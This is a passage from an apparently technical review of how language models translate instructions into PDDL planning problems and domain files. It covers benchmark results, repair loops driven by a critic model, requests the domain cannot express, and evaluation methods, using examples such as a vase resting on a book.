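Some of the wrong files still described the right task. Models declared types for the objects, such as `b1 - block`, although the domain file in the prompt used no types. Such a file can have the correct initial state and goal and still fail the comparison. GPT-4 made the same mistake in LLM+P's five-block example, but these models had been given the domain's vocabulary and GPT-4 had not. This is a real fault in a translator, since the solver accepts only that vocabulary, but it is less dangerous than misunderstanding the goal because a planner that checks types will reject the file. The difference of almost 70 percentage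 points between solvable and correct files therefore probably overstates how many would have led a robot to carry out the wrong task.

An earlier version of the benchmark covered only Blocksworld and Gripper. On that version, 82.2% of the files GPT-4o wrote were valid and solvable, and 35.1% were correct. In the later version, the first figure is higher and the second is lower. The test sets differ, so this comparison is weak evidence about GPT-4o itself, but it shows that a higher rate of solvable files doesn't always come with a higher rate of correct ones.

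The researchers also fine-tuned smaller open-weight models, training them further on pairs from the benchmark. The best of them reached 34.2%, more than GPT-4o. In the earlier version, a fine-tuned Gemma model with two billion parameters had done extremely well on most tasks of the kinds it had seen in training. The later test set contains arrangements that were not in the training data, as well as all of Floortile. The lower score suggests that the models had learned the patterns of particular tasks more than a general ability to translate.

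### Why abstract and large problems are harder

GPT-4o did worse on abstract descriptions than on explicit ones. Explicit descriptions require little more than transcribing each sentence as one fact, while abstract ones leave the model to work out the arrangement. To translate "all blocks are in a single tower" for ten blocks, it has to choose an order, write nine facts about which block is on which, and avoid using any block twice. Files were also parseable more often when both the start and the goal were explicit.

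Larger problems were also harder, partly because they contain more facts and one wrong fact is usually enough to make a file incorrect. If a model got each fact right 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would write a fully correct file with 18 facts in about 70% of cases and one with 60 facts in about 30%. Real mistakes are not independent, since a model that misreads a convention will tend to repeat the error, but longer files still leave more room for mistakes.

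Rosa and colleagues report high scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but their samples were small, and the problems whose meaning they could check had on average 13 initial facts and about five goal conditions. In the same tests, the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 26.7% without a worked example and 41.7% with one. The newer models have clearly improved, but they could score lower on files with 60 or 80 facts.

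### Three domains and a known answer

The equivalence check covers only the three domains for which the researchers wrote completion rules. All three use STRIPS, the basic subset of PDDL, in which preconditions and goals are plain lists of facts. STRIPS can't express durations, quantities such as fuel, or actions with uncertain results. Extending the check to another domain requires an expert who knows which facts follow from which, and a missing rule could make the check reject a correct file.

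Planetarium's descriptions come from templates, and their wording is sometimes odd. One instruction is to "stack the blocks into 1 towers of equal heights", but the five blocks already form a single tower, so the reference problem needs no actions. Every instruction is also complete and has a reference file, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can seek clarification or, as in the tests by Balyo and colleagues, recognise a request that the domain file cannot express.

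The check also needs the reference file, which a deployed system lacks. Rosa and colleagues therefore left the check out of their repair loop and used it only to score files that the pipeline had already accepted or failed to repair.

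## Accepting a problem file when there is no reference answer

A deployed system must decide whether to act based on the user's instruction, the domain file and the problem file that the translator has just written. Rosa and colleagues built a pipeline that makes this decision automatically.

### Five checks and up to three attempts

The pipeline accepts a problem file only if it passes five checks:

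1. A parser reads the file and reports syntax errors.
2. A conformance checker compares it with the domain file. The problem file must declare every object it uses, and each predicate must exist in the domain file and have the right number and types of arguments.
3. A planner searches for a plan.
4. VAL validates the plan.
5. A language model, the critic, reads the instruction, both files and the results of the other checks, and judges whether the problem file describes the task that the user asked for.

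Only the critic compares the file with the instruction. The loose goal from the three-block example, where "b1 on top" became "nothing is on b1", passes the other four checks.

The prompt instructs the critic to accept the file if the other checks have succeeded, unless it can point to a concrete contradiction or omission and name a fix.

When a file fails, the translator receives the original inputs, its previous file and a list of the reported faults, and is told to correct them with the smallest set of changes. It has three attempts, one draft and two repairs. The loop ends early if the translator returns the same file again or the checks produce no usable feedback.

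This design works as intended only if every instruction describes a solvable task. A faithful translation of an impossible request fails the third check, and the model is then prompted for a file that a planner can solve. The easiest way to produce one may be to drop a goal condition. DRAGO, the repair system in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), guards against this by rejecting any repair that leaves fewer facts in the goal.

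### Accepted files and correct files

Rosa and colleagues ran the pipeline on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, with and without a worked example in the prompt. They counted a file as correct if it was equivalent to the reference under Planetarium's graph comparison.

| Translator | Worked example | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 58.3% | 41.7% |
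| GPT-5.5 | no | 100% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 100% | 100% |

Acceptance was weak evidence that a file from GPT-4.1 mini was correct. Without an example, the pipeline accepted 30 of the model's 60 files, but only 16 of the 60 were correct, so at least 14 of the accepted files were wrong. With an example, it accepted 35 files, 12 of them wrong, and rejected two correct ones.

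GPT-5.5's acceptance and correctness rates were both 98.3% (57 of 58 files), but the pipeline accepted one wrong file and the critic rejected one correct file. GPT-5.5 then returned the rejected file unchanged, which ended the loop. Without an example, the pipeline accepted all 59 files, including four that passed the parser, the planner, VAL and the critic but differed in meaning from the reference.

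The benchmark has a fault that bears on these scores. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of Planetarium's 6,172 Floortile descriptions contradict their own reference files. The templates put the robot's name where its position should be, as in "The robot is at tile robot1", and they reverse every statement about which tile is above or to the right of another. A faithful translation is therefore marked wrong. All four models that Vaccarino and colleagues tested scored zero on the 58 faulty problems in the sample. After the researchers corrected the descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 49 of the 58 right.

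Rosa and colleagues do not explain how they chose their Floortile problems, but Opus 4.7 could hardly have reached 100% on a sample with many faulty descriptions. Faulty descriptions make up 19% of Planetarium's full test set, so GPT-4o's 2024 score of 24.8% probably understates its ability. If GPT-4o failed on all the faulty descriptions, it was right on about 31% of the rest, which is still low.

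A larger sample supports the high scores of newer models. Without a worked example or any repair, Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct files for 239 of the 242 sound problems that Vaccarino and colleagues gave it. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote correct files for about 72%, so users cannot assume that every current model is this accurate.

### Twenty instructions in a row

A household robot receives many instructions, and a rate that looks high for one of them can be low for a week's worth. If each translation is correct with probability 0.932, as for GPT-5.5 without an example, and errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct translations in a row is

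$$0.932^{20} \approx 0.24$$

With an example, 56 of the 57 accepted files were correct, which gives about 70% for twenty in a row.

The samples are too small to estimate these numbers precisely. For four errors in 59 files, a 95% confidence interval on the error rate runs from about 3% to 16%, so the chance that twenty files are all correct could be anywhere from 3% to 58%. Opus 4.7 may also make errors despite its perfect score, since a model that mistranslates 5% of instructions would still get 60 out of 60 right about once in 22 tries.

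The errors are also probably not independent. Vaccarino and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 translate the same 300 problems three times, and the attempts disagreed on only one problem. Its errors therefore seem to depend much more on the instruction than on chance. The average number of errors stays the same, about 1.4 in twenty at GPT-5.5's rate, but they are spread unevenly across owners. One owner may never give an instruction that the model mistranslates, while another may give one every morning and get the same wrong goal each time. Asking the model again or taking a majority vote among several attempts corrects few of these errors. For Sonnet 4.6, choosing the most common of three answers raised the score from 79.7% to 80.0% on the sample that included the faulty descriptions.

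### Numeric and temporal problems

PDDL 2.1 adds quantities, such as fuel, and actions that take time. Rosa and colleagues tested it on 60 problems about moving crates, driving trucks and operating planetary rovers. Each problem also specifies a quantity for the planner to minimise or maximise. Planetarium's equivalence check does not cover these domains, so the team used a stricter comparison. The objects, initial facts, goal facts and quantity to optimise must all match the reference, except for object names.

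| Translator | Worked example | Accepted | Match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 93.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 100% | 21.7% |

The strict comparison rejects some files that have the right meaning, so the gap between 98.3% and 6.7% does not mean that GPT-5.5 misunderstood nine instructions in ten. The comparison does not add implied facts to a goal, so it treats a goal for a three-block tower that includes `(on-table b3)` as different from one that omits it. It also rejects a file that leaves out a distance no sensible plan would use. On the Planetarium problems, where both comparisons were available, 11 of GPT-5.5's 59 accepted files failed the strict one, and seven of those 11 had the right meaning.

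Some mismatches are real errors, however. In one rover problem, the user wanted a soil sample from a particular place, the data sent to the lander, and as few recharges as possible. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the correct goal but left out the instruction to minimise recharges. The critic accepted the file, even though a planner given that file could return a plan with unnecessary recharges.

*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports more serious losses in scheduling tasks. The models' PDDL 2.1 files matched 99% of the actions but only 24% of the durations, 10% of the dependencies between actions and 1% of the goals. A planner could still solve such files, but its plans might skip actions the original task required.

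The true error rate for GPT-5.5's numeric and temporal files therefore lies somewhere in a very wide range. Rosa and colleagues also report results for three classical domains without an equivalence check. There, the pipeline accepted all of GPT-5.5's files with and without an example, but the example raised the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 98.3%. Most of those mismatches were probably harmless differences in convention that one example is enough to teach. In the numeric and temporal problems, an example raised the matching share only from 6.7% to 13.3%, so either the conventions are harder to pick up or more of the differences are mistakes.

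Other evaluations use a fixed rule to decide whether to accept a file. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) counts every mismatch with the reference as a failure, because the planner often crashed on the paper's very large problems. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses the planner's success as its main score. GPT-5.5's numeric and temporal files, written without an example, would score about 7% under a rule like the first and 100% under the second.

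### When the critic is wrong

Rosa and colleagues checked the critic by hand on 24 files from the runs in which GPT-4.1 mini was both translator and critic. They judged each file against the instruction, so a harmless difference from the reference did not count as an error.

| | Faithful to the instruction | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with the human judgment in 13 of the 24 cases, barely better than chance. The researchers picked the files to cover different kinds of outcome, so the results do not give the critic's error rate in normal use, but they do show that it both accepted bad files and rejected good ones.

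In one of the wrong rejections, the file listed a crate as both clear and standing on another crate. The critic marked this as a contradiction, although the file matched the reference. In that domain, "clear" means that nothing is on top of the crate, so both facts can be true.

A wrong rejection can do lasting damage because it makes the translator change a correct file. In the three classical domains without an equivalence check, repair reduced the share of GPT-4.1 mini's files that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7% without an example and from 71.7% to 65.0% with one. Without an example, the pipeline accepted one more file after repair than before, but six fewer files matched the reference. Some of the files that stopped matching may still have had the right meaning, but the reference was the only standard available for judging them.

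False alarms also occur with newer models. For example, 59 of Opus 4.7's 60 first drafts for Planetarium were correct, but the pipeline initially accepted only 55 of the 60, so at least four correct files went back for repair. The repairs did no harm in this case, and all 60 final files were correct.

Sonnet 4.6 did much worse in the experiments by Vaccarino and colleagues, who asked it to list possible faults in its own files and then rewrite the files to fix them. Over three runs on 300 Planetarium problems, the rewrites corrected six wrong files and broke 90 correct ones. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Rosa and colleagues told their critic to accept when in doubt and their translator to change as little as possible.

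For comparison, Vaccarino and colleagues also tried repairing only the files that caused a parser or solver error. This did not change the Planetarium scores of Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, because all their wrong files ran without an error.

In DRAGO, the model still repairs the file, but fixed rules replace its self-review. One rule compares numbers in the text, such as "five blocks", with the objects that the file declares, and another looks for goal facts that no sequence of actions could achieve. DRAGO keeps a rewrite only if it reduces the number of rule violations. Across four models on Planetarium, DRAGO fixed 104 files and broke 12, while self-review fixed 159 and broke 254. But the rules cannot detect a solvable file that describes a different task, and DRAGO raised Sonnet 4.6's score by less than one percentage point.

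A critic may also fail because it has read the instruction. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that a model that knows a program should sort a list will tend to read sorting into its specification, even if the specification requires less. In their tool, one model therefore describes the formal specification in English without having read the request, and another compares this description with the request. For the swapped household goal, the description would place the mustard in the recycle bin and the can in the pantry, making the mistake obvious.

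They tested the tool on program contracts and mathematical theorems. For contracts in Dafny, a language for verified programs, the score was the average of the share of faithful contracts the judge accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. A single model that read both texts scored 84.0%, and the two-step method scored 93.1%. Part of the gain came from a better prompt, since the single model reached 88.9% when given the same list of harmless rewordings and typical faults. When the comparing model also saw the specification, the benefit almost disappeared with the strongest judge.

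Even the two-step method rejected about 8% of the faithful Dafny contracts and accepted 5.5% of the faulty ones. Suppose the same rates held for planning, and a translator got 68 of 1,000 files wrong, which was GPT-5.5's error rate without an example. The critic would reject 64 of the wrong files, but also about 77 correct ones. If the translator made only ten mistakes in 1,000, nine out of ten rejections would be false alarms. A good translator leaves few errors to fix and many correct files that the critic could damage, which may be why self-review harmed Sonnet 4.6 so much more than Gemma 4 31B, a weaker open-weight model for which fixes and new errors nearly balanced.

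*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another step after the translation into a formal language and back into English. A model formalises the English description again, and a program tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The paper treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient. The English description of the swapped household goal, for example, is accurate, so formalising that description produces the same swapped goal, and the test finds no difference. The method can detect meaning lost in the later translations, but catching an error in the first one requires a separate comparison with the original request.

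### Requests that the domain file cannot express

Every problem in the tests by Rosa and colleagues has a correct translation, but users will also ask for things that the domain file has no symbols for. Balyo and colleagues deliberately included such requests, which made up 45 of the 90 goals in their set. All 45 came from video games, where testers wanted, for example, to jump ten times or hide under a staircase.

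Their prompt gives the model an alternative to writing a goal. It lists four reasons why a request might be inexpressible:

- Classical planning with numbers cannot express it at all.
- The domain file lacks a matching predicate or function.
- The available objects are not sufficient.
- The request is too ambiguous.

In any of these cases the model should begin its answer with "Goal cannot be expressed" and explain the problem in two or three sentences. Otherwise it should return only the goal clause. The fixed opening lets a program recognise a refusal and pass the explanation to the user. Balyo and colleagues counted a refusal of an inexpressible goal as correct without checking the explanation.

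| Model | Correct answers | Inexpressible goals translated (of 45) | Expressible goals refused (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |

The percentages correspond to 33 wrong answers. In 18 of them, a model translated an inexpressible request, and in nine it refused an expressible one. One answer had invalid syntax, which leaves about five well-formed goals with the wrong meaning. A planner would therefore have received around 23 wrong goals among 278 well-formed ones, or about one in twelve, mostly from requests that had no right translation. This share would be lower in a workplace where inexpressible requests are rarer.

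Some inexpressible requests are also harder to recognise than others. A model should easily recognise that a planning goal cannot test keyboard shortcuts or find out whether the game crashes with 1,000 units. A request to destroy the enemy's base within 30 minutes is harder, because the domain file may cover everything except the time limit. Balyo and colleagues do not report which requests the models got wrong, so the error rate for requests like this could be well above the average of 7%. Deciding which requests are expressible is also partly a matter of judgment. The researchers classed "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible, although the goal clause can specify only the amount.

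Refusing an expressible goal takes a little of the user's time. She reads the explanation, sees the model's mistake, and rephrases the request or asks an expert. If the model translates an inexpressible goal, she gets a plan and has no reason to suspect that it is wrong. For example, Balyo and colleagues classed a request to eliminate an opponent with a shotgun as inexpressible. A model might write a goal that only requires the opponent's health to be zero. The planner could then use a pistol, and the tester would record that the shotgun works. Another request was to verify that a player cannot shoot without ammunition. If the goal only requires the ammunition to be zero, the plan empties the gun and never tries to fire it, so the test passes even if the game lets the player shoot without ammunition.

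The checks that Rosa and colleagues use would probably not stop such goals. Every symbol exists, the planner finds a plan and VAL confirms it, so only the critic could still reject the file. Its prompt forbids repairs that the domain file cannot express and recommends acceptance when no concrete fix is available. No such fix exists for the shotgun request, so a critic that follows its instructions may accept the file even if it detects the missing weapon. The translator cannot report the problem either, because its prompt allows only PDDL as output. A pipeline for real users would need to let both models report that a request does not fit the domain, and stop when either does.

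## Planning domains written by language models

LLM+P, Planetarium and the repair pipeline of Rosa and colleagues all start from a domain file written by people. Rosa and colleagues assume that this file is correct and say that generating it is harder. A model that also writes the domain file decides which actions exist, when the planner may use them and what they change. Unlike a mistake in a problem file, which affects one task, a mistake in the domain file affects every task that uses it, which can mean hundreds in game testing.

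### The book under the vase

Suppose a glass vase stands on a book, the book lies on a table, and the owner wants the book on the shelf. The goal `(at book shelf)` is right, and so is the rest of the problem file. A language model has written the domain file, and its `pick-up` action is the one that was good enough for the mustard bottle and the soup can. It has three preconditions:

```
:precondition (and (robot-at ?place) (at ?thing ?place) (hand-empty))
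```

Nothing stood on the bottle or the can, but the action needs a fourth precondition, `(clear ?thing)`, to handle the book. This precondition means that nothing stands on the thing. The file also has a `take-off` action, which lifts one thing off another and makes the lower one clear.

| Shortest plan with `(clear ?thing)` | Shortest plan without it |
|---|---|
| Take the vase off the book | Pick up the book |
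| Put the vase on the table | Move to the shelf |
| Pick up the book | Put the book on the shelf |
| Move to the shelf | |
| Put the book on the shelf | |

An optimal planner returns the three-action plan, and the vase probably ends up on the floor. VAL accepts the plan because it uses the same faulty domain file to check it. In the planner's final state the vase is still on the book, because none of the three actions changes `(on vase book)`. Adding "the vase must not be broken" to the goal wouldn't help unless an action in the domain file can break the vase.

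Removing a precondition can make more plans valid but never rules any out, so every solvable task stays solvable and the planner reports no failure. Omitting an effect that makes a fact false usually has the same result. For example, if `pick-up` left `(hand-empty)` true, the robot could hold several objects in one hand.

Other mistakes rule out plans that should work. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) describes models that wrote an action for lifting a block off a stack but left out the effect of making the block underneath clear. The planner then treats that block as still covered and may find no plan. If it finds none, the user at least knows that something is wrong.

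In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote an action for picking an object up from a piece of furniture. It overlooked that other objects might be stacked on top of that object, although it had the predicates for describing a stack.

### Writing one action at a time

Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 build each domain file action by action. The prompt contained two worked examples from Blocksworld, a description of the robot and its surroundings, a description of one action, and a list of the predicates defined so far. GPT-4 replied with the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, and explained any new predicate in English. The predicate list started empty and grew with each action.

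After the last action, the process ran a second time with the full list, because a later action can reveal a fact that matters for an earlier one. For instance, until GPT-4 writes the action for opening a cupboard, it might overlook that some furniture has to be opened.

Syntax errors reported by VAL went straight back to the model. For errors of meaning, GPT-4 translated each action into English, and a person replied in English, for example by pointing out that the robot should no longer be able to pick up an item after mashing it. GPT-4 then revised the PDDL.

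To measure the quality of the first drafts, graduate students who knew PDDL marked every correction that the files needed.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and facts | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | 218 or more |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | 94 or more |

Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors, so a validator alone would have left the other 56 in place. GPT-4 made about 2.4 errors per action in the household domain and one per three actions in Logistics and Tyreworld. Both of these come from planning competitions, and GPT-4 may have seen their domain files in training. The household domain, which has a one-armed robot and stricter physical constraints than common benchmarks, is probably a better guide to how GPT-4 would do with a new robot.

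Some of the corrections concerned harmless redundancy, such as requiring that an object the robot is already holding be one it can pick up. In a further test, GPT-4 received only minimal descriptions of the household actions and made about 45 errors. The graders judged these files by a looser standard, whether the actions connected sensibly with each other, so the result doesn't show that less information helps.

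GPT-4 fixed all 56 errors of meaning after 59 messages. One message repeated an earlier point, and two dealt with new errors that GPT-4 had introduced. With the corrected files, Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all the Logistics tasks. The remaining failures came from mistranslated goals. When GPT-4 planned alone, it solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks.

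These success rates come from domain files that experts had already corrected. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could correct an error once somebody had spotted it, but Guan and colleagues did not study how users would find errors. Even the corrected household domain led to some odd plans. The planner sometimes put a knife on a toaster unnecessarily, because nothing in the rules discouraged it.

### Scoring a domain file automatically

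Expert review is slow, so later studies automatically compare the generated file with a reference. Requiring an exact match would reject many correct files, because two correct domain files can use different predicates or split the conditions differently.

Vyas and colleagues compare the preconditions and effects of a generated action with those of the reference action. The reference action has preconditions $A_{pre}$ and effects $A_{ef}$, and the generated action has preconditions $\hat A_{pre}$ and effects $\hat A_{ef}$. The symbol Δ denotes the items that appear in only one of two sets.

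$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{|A_{pre}\,\Delta\,\hat A_{pre}| + |A_{ef}\,\Delta\,\hat A_{ef}|}{|A_{pre}\cup\hat A_{pre}| + |A_{ef}\cup\hat A_{ef}|}$$

The correct `pick-up` has four preconditions and three effects. The faulty one is missing one of the preconditions, so its similarity is 1 − 1/7, or 86%, but the robot would still pull the book out from under the vase. Vyas and colleagues had 20 models from before 2025 write individual actions for 160 instructions. The models' actions were often close to the reference but much less often equivalent to it. A close match is useful to an expert who will edit the file, but it is weak evidence that the file is safe to plan with.

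*Text2World* (2025), a benchmark with 103 environments, scores predicates, parameters, preconditions and effects separately. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's items that are right with the share of the reference items that the model found. For the faulty action, the precondition score is again 86%, and the effects score is 100%. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), even the strongest models on the benchmark scored modestly on preconditions and effects without rounds of error correction. Scoring each part separately can also penalise a correct action for including a redundant condition or using different but equivalent predicates.

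A second approach tests whether plans from one domain work in the other. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use it for their main results. Let Π be a problem with the reference domain and Π′ the same problem with the generated one. A planner collects a sample of plans for each, $P$ and $P'$, and VAL checks every plan under the other domain's rules. If $k$ of the plans in $P$ also work for Π′, and $k'$ of the plans in $P'$ also work for Π, the score is

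$$\text{score} = \frac{k/|P| \;+\; k'/|P'|}{2}$$

The first fraction falls when the generated domain rejects plans that should work, and the second falls when it allows plans that shouldn't. For the book and the vase, suppose $P$ contains only the five-action plan and $P'$ contains both plans from the table. The five-action plan works in both domains and the three-action plan works only in the faulty one, so the score is ½(1 + ½), or 75%.

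The faulty domain could score 100% on a problem with no stacked objects. If one evaluation problem in five has a stacked object and the others score perfectly, the average is 95%. A domain with an average this high could still contain an important error, and even a perfect score covers only the sampled plans. The method also needs a correct reference domain, and both domains must use the same names for the actions and for the facts in the problem files.

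The remaining option is to run the plan in a simulator or under the reference rules and check whether it reaches the goal. This method allows the most variation in wording, because the model can structure its domain file in any way, but it tests only the plans that the planner returns. A file with the vase mistake passes every task without stacked objects, and it would also pass the other tasks in a simulator that doesn't model falling glass. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* also describes evidence that task success is not a sufficient measure of how well a model represents its world.

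### Searching for a better domain

Oswald and colleagues start much as Guan and colleagues did, with the model writing one action after another, but programs then supply the feedback. They gave the system five practice problems for each domain and used the reference domain to prepare two kinds of feedback:

- Plan feedback uses plans that work under the reference rules. If the generated domain rejects one, VAL's error report goes to the model.
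- Landmark feedback uses sets of actions of which every correct plan must contain at least one. If a plan from the generated domain contains none of them, the model receives the plan and the list of expected actions.

Plan feedback cannot reveal the vase mistake, because the correct five-action plan still works in the faulty domain. Landmark feedback can reveal it, because every correct plan takes the vase off the book and the three-action plan does not. The program reports the missing action.

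The simplest version picks one feedback message at random, asks for a revised domain file and repeats this up to 15 times. The search version tries up to ten messages for the same file and keeps all the resulting files as candidates. It ranks candidates higher if they accept more of the known plans, continues from the highest-ranked one, and stops when a candidate accepts every known plan.

Each model made 20 attempts at each of eight domains. In the table, the percentage is the average plan-exchange score, and the number in parentheses is how many of the 160 attempts scored 100%.

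| Model | No feedback | Plan feedback | Landmark feedback | Both, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% (17) | 64% (31) | 71% (35) | 71% (34) |
| GPT-5 nano | 46% (30) | 58% (44) | 61% (42) | 66% (43) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44% (13) | 47% (15) | 48% (22) | 48% (18) |

Feedback roughly doubled how often GPT-5 mini wrote a perfect domain file, but about four attempts in five were still imperfect. Even in Blocksworld, which appears in textbooks and many papers, only 4 of its 20 attempts were perfect without feedback, and 5 were with search and both kinds of feedback. The paper emphasises that combining search with both kinds of feedback produced at least one perfect file for every domain. For one of the two domains based on Pac-Man, only one attempt in 20 was perfect, and a user without the reference domain would have no reliable way to tell which.

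The search can also do worse than messages chosen at random. In Miconic, GPT-5 mini averaged 70% with the search and 93% with random messages of both kinds. One reason may be that the search stops when the domain file accepts every known plan. A file that is too permissive can pass this test before the landmark messages have corrected it. The faulty file for the book and the vase, for example, would pass immediately.

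GPT-5 nano's results in a checkers domain show a similar pattern. With both kinds of feedback and search, its 20 attempts averaged 50%, with almost no variation. A domain file scores 50% if it accepts every reference plan but none of its own sampled plans work under the reference rules. The opposite combination would also give 50%, but it is less likely because the search favours files that accept the reference plans. If this reading is right, the feedback removed the errors that block correct plans but left those that allow impossible ones.

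Stronger models may do better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote nearly flawless problem files for simple tasks, but those tests supplied the domain's rules, so the results don't show how well the models would write them.

### Descriptions that leave out the obvious

Instructions for a domain file can list every precondition and effect, but then the user has already worked out most of the domain. Huang and Zhang tested models on descriptions that sound more like ordinary speech. They gave the models only a description and the names and parameters of the actions, and had them write both the domain file and the problem file. PROC2PDDL, an earlier benchmark, had asked models only for the preconditions and effects of actions and supplied the rest.

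The descriptions came in three styles. Heavily templated descriptions list, for each action, the facts that must be true before it and the facts that become true or false after it. Moderately templated descriptions state the same restrictions in fuller sentences. Natural descriptions give general rules, such as that the robot can move only the top block of a stack, and leave the reader to work out the rest. A planner produced plans from the files, and VAL checked those plans under the reference rules.

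| Correct plans out of 100 | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, heavily templated | 89 | 94 | 84 |
| Blocksworld, moderately templated | 67 | 70 | 75 |
| Blocksworld, natural | 60 | 68 | 81 |
| Logistics, heavily templated | 13 | 47 | 64 |
| Logistics, moderately templated | 13 | 39 | 73 |
| Logistics, natural | 2 | 7 | 9 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models date from early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 handled natural descriptions of Blocksworld almost as well as templated ones, but all three models failed on nearly all the naturally described Logistics tasks, which involve moving packages by truck and plane. On Barman, which has 12 actions and 13 predicates, no model got more than two plans right, even from the heavily templated text.

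With natural descriptions of Logistics, the planner found a plan for 51 of DeepSeek-R1's 100 attempts, but only nine of these plans were correct. With heavily templated descriptions, it found 64 plans, all of them correct. VAL also rejects a plan whose object names differ from the reference, so some of the 42 plans counted as wrong may have been right in substance. Still, finding a plan was good evidence for the files when the description was templated and poor evidence when it was natural, although only the wording differed.

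A likely cause is what natural descriptions omit. People know that they can lift the top block of a stack because nothing is on it, so nobody says that it is "clear", and the models often left this fact out. Unfamiliar words don't seem to be the main cause, because when Huang and Zhang replaced the Blocksworld vocabulary with nonsense but kept the heavy template, o3-mini got 95 plans right, about as many as before, though GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did worse.

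GPT-4o made many more mistakes in the domain file in Logistics than in Blocksworld. Of 20 failures in natural Blocksworld, 18 involved the problem file and two involved the domain file. Of 20 failures in natural Logistics, 19 involved the problem file and all 20 involved the domain file, and 17 of those domain files had a wrong precondition.

Rosa and colleagues tested models from 2026 on problem files but note that much of the text they used was also fairly formal and close to the structure of PDDL. The models' high scores are therefore weak evidence of how current models would handle a casual description of a kitchen.

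### Do domain files still need experts?

Balyo and colleagues argue, citing a 2025 paper by Vallati and colleagues, that language models cannot yet replace planning experts in providing domain models. Relying on experts adds little work in their game testing, because the rules need revising only after a major update. Vyas and colleagues would have a language model draft the domain model and an expert refine it.

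Others want to reduce the expert's role or remove it. Guan and colleagues designed their English interface for users who don't know PDDL. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) describe their method as a pipeline "without experts". According to Oswald and colleagues, the method has a model write several versions of each action, then filters them with a sentence encoder, which represents the meaning of text as numbers. Oswald and colleagues also suggest that landmark feedback could make the task accessible to non-experts. This seems plausible, because a user who has never seen PDDL can say that the vase has to come off the book first. But in their experiments a program derived the landmarks from the correct domain file, and they leave tests with real users to future work.

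The disagreement is largely about who notices a missing constraint. An English summary of the faulty `pick-up` action would be easy to read and would accurately list its conditions: the robot must be at the place, the thing must be there and the hand must be empty. To spot the problem, the reader has to think of a vase that the summary doesn't mention. An expert has the same difficulty but is more likely to test each action against awkward cases out of habit. A sentence encoder probably wouldn't help if the original description doesn't mention stacked objects either.

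*LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey, warns that methods which generate a single domain may fail to capture all the necessary constraints. Generating several candidates could help. If one version of `pick-up` requires the book to be clear and another doesn't, a planner can find a task on which the two give different results, and software can ask the owner whether the robot may take a book out from under a vase. She can answer without knowing PDDL. But if every candidate lacks the condition, the planner finds the same three-action plan with each of them, and the software doesn't ask her.

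For now, the evidence favours expert review wherever a wrong plan could do damage. Guan and colleagues had the best-documented success, on 48 household and Logistics tasks, but they relied on experts to find the errors. The automated feedback used by Oswald and colleagues required an existing, correct domain file.

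## Robot commands in temporal logic

A robot that only has to travel between known places can use a map in place of a domain file. The map tells the planner which moves are possible, and the translator states where the robot must go, in what order, and what it must avoid. Liu and colleagues built Lang2LTL for commands of this kind. Suppose a user wants the robot to go to the store on Main Street at least twice, but only after the bank, and to avoid First Street. Lang2LTL works in five steps:

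1. GPT-4 copies out the phrases that name places.
2. The system grounds each phrase by linking it to an entry in the map's database.
3. It replaces the phrases with letters, which leaves "go to A at least twice, but only after B, and avoid C".
4. T5, a much smaller language model, translates this sentence pattern into a formula about A, B and C.
5. The system puts the map entries back in place of the letters.

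Because of the letters, T5 has to handle at most ten operators and five symbols in any city, so Liu and colleagues could train it on commands from many settings and use it with a new map without retraining.

In step 2, a language model turns the phrase $r$ and the description $z_k$ of each map entry (its name, street and type of business, for instance) into vectors $v(r)$ and $v(z_k)$. The system picks the entry whose vector points in the most similar direction:

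$$k^* = \arg\max_k \frac{v(r)\cdot v(z_k)}{\lVert v(r)\rVert\,\lVert v(z_k)\rVert}$$

This rule has no minimum similarity, so it assigns every phrase an entry. If a user asks for a pharmacy in a district that has none, the formula might contain a supermarket instead, and the planner would find a route to it.

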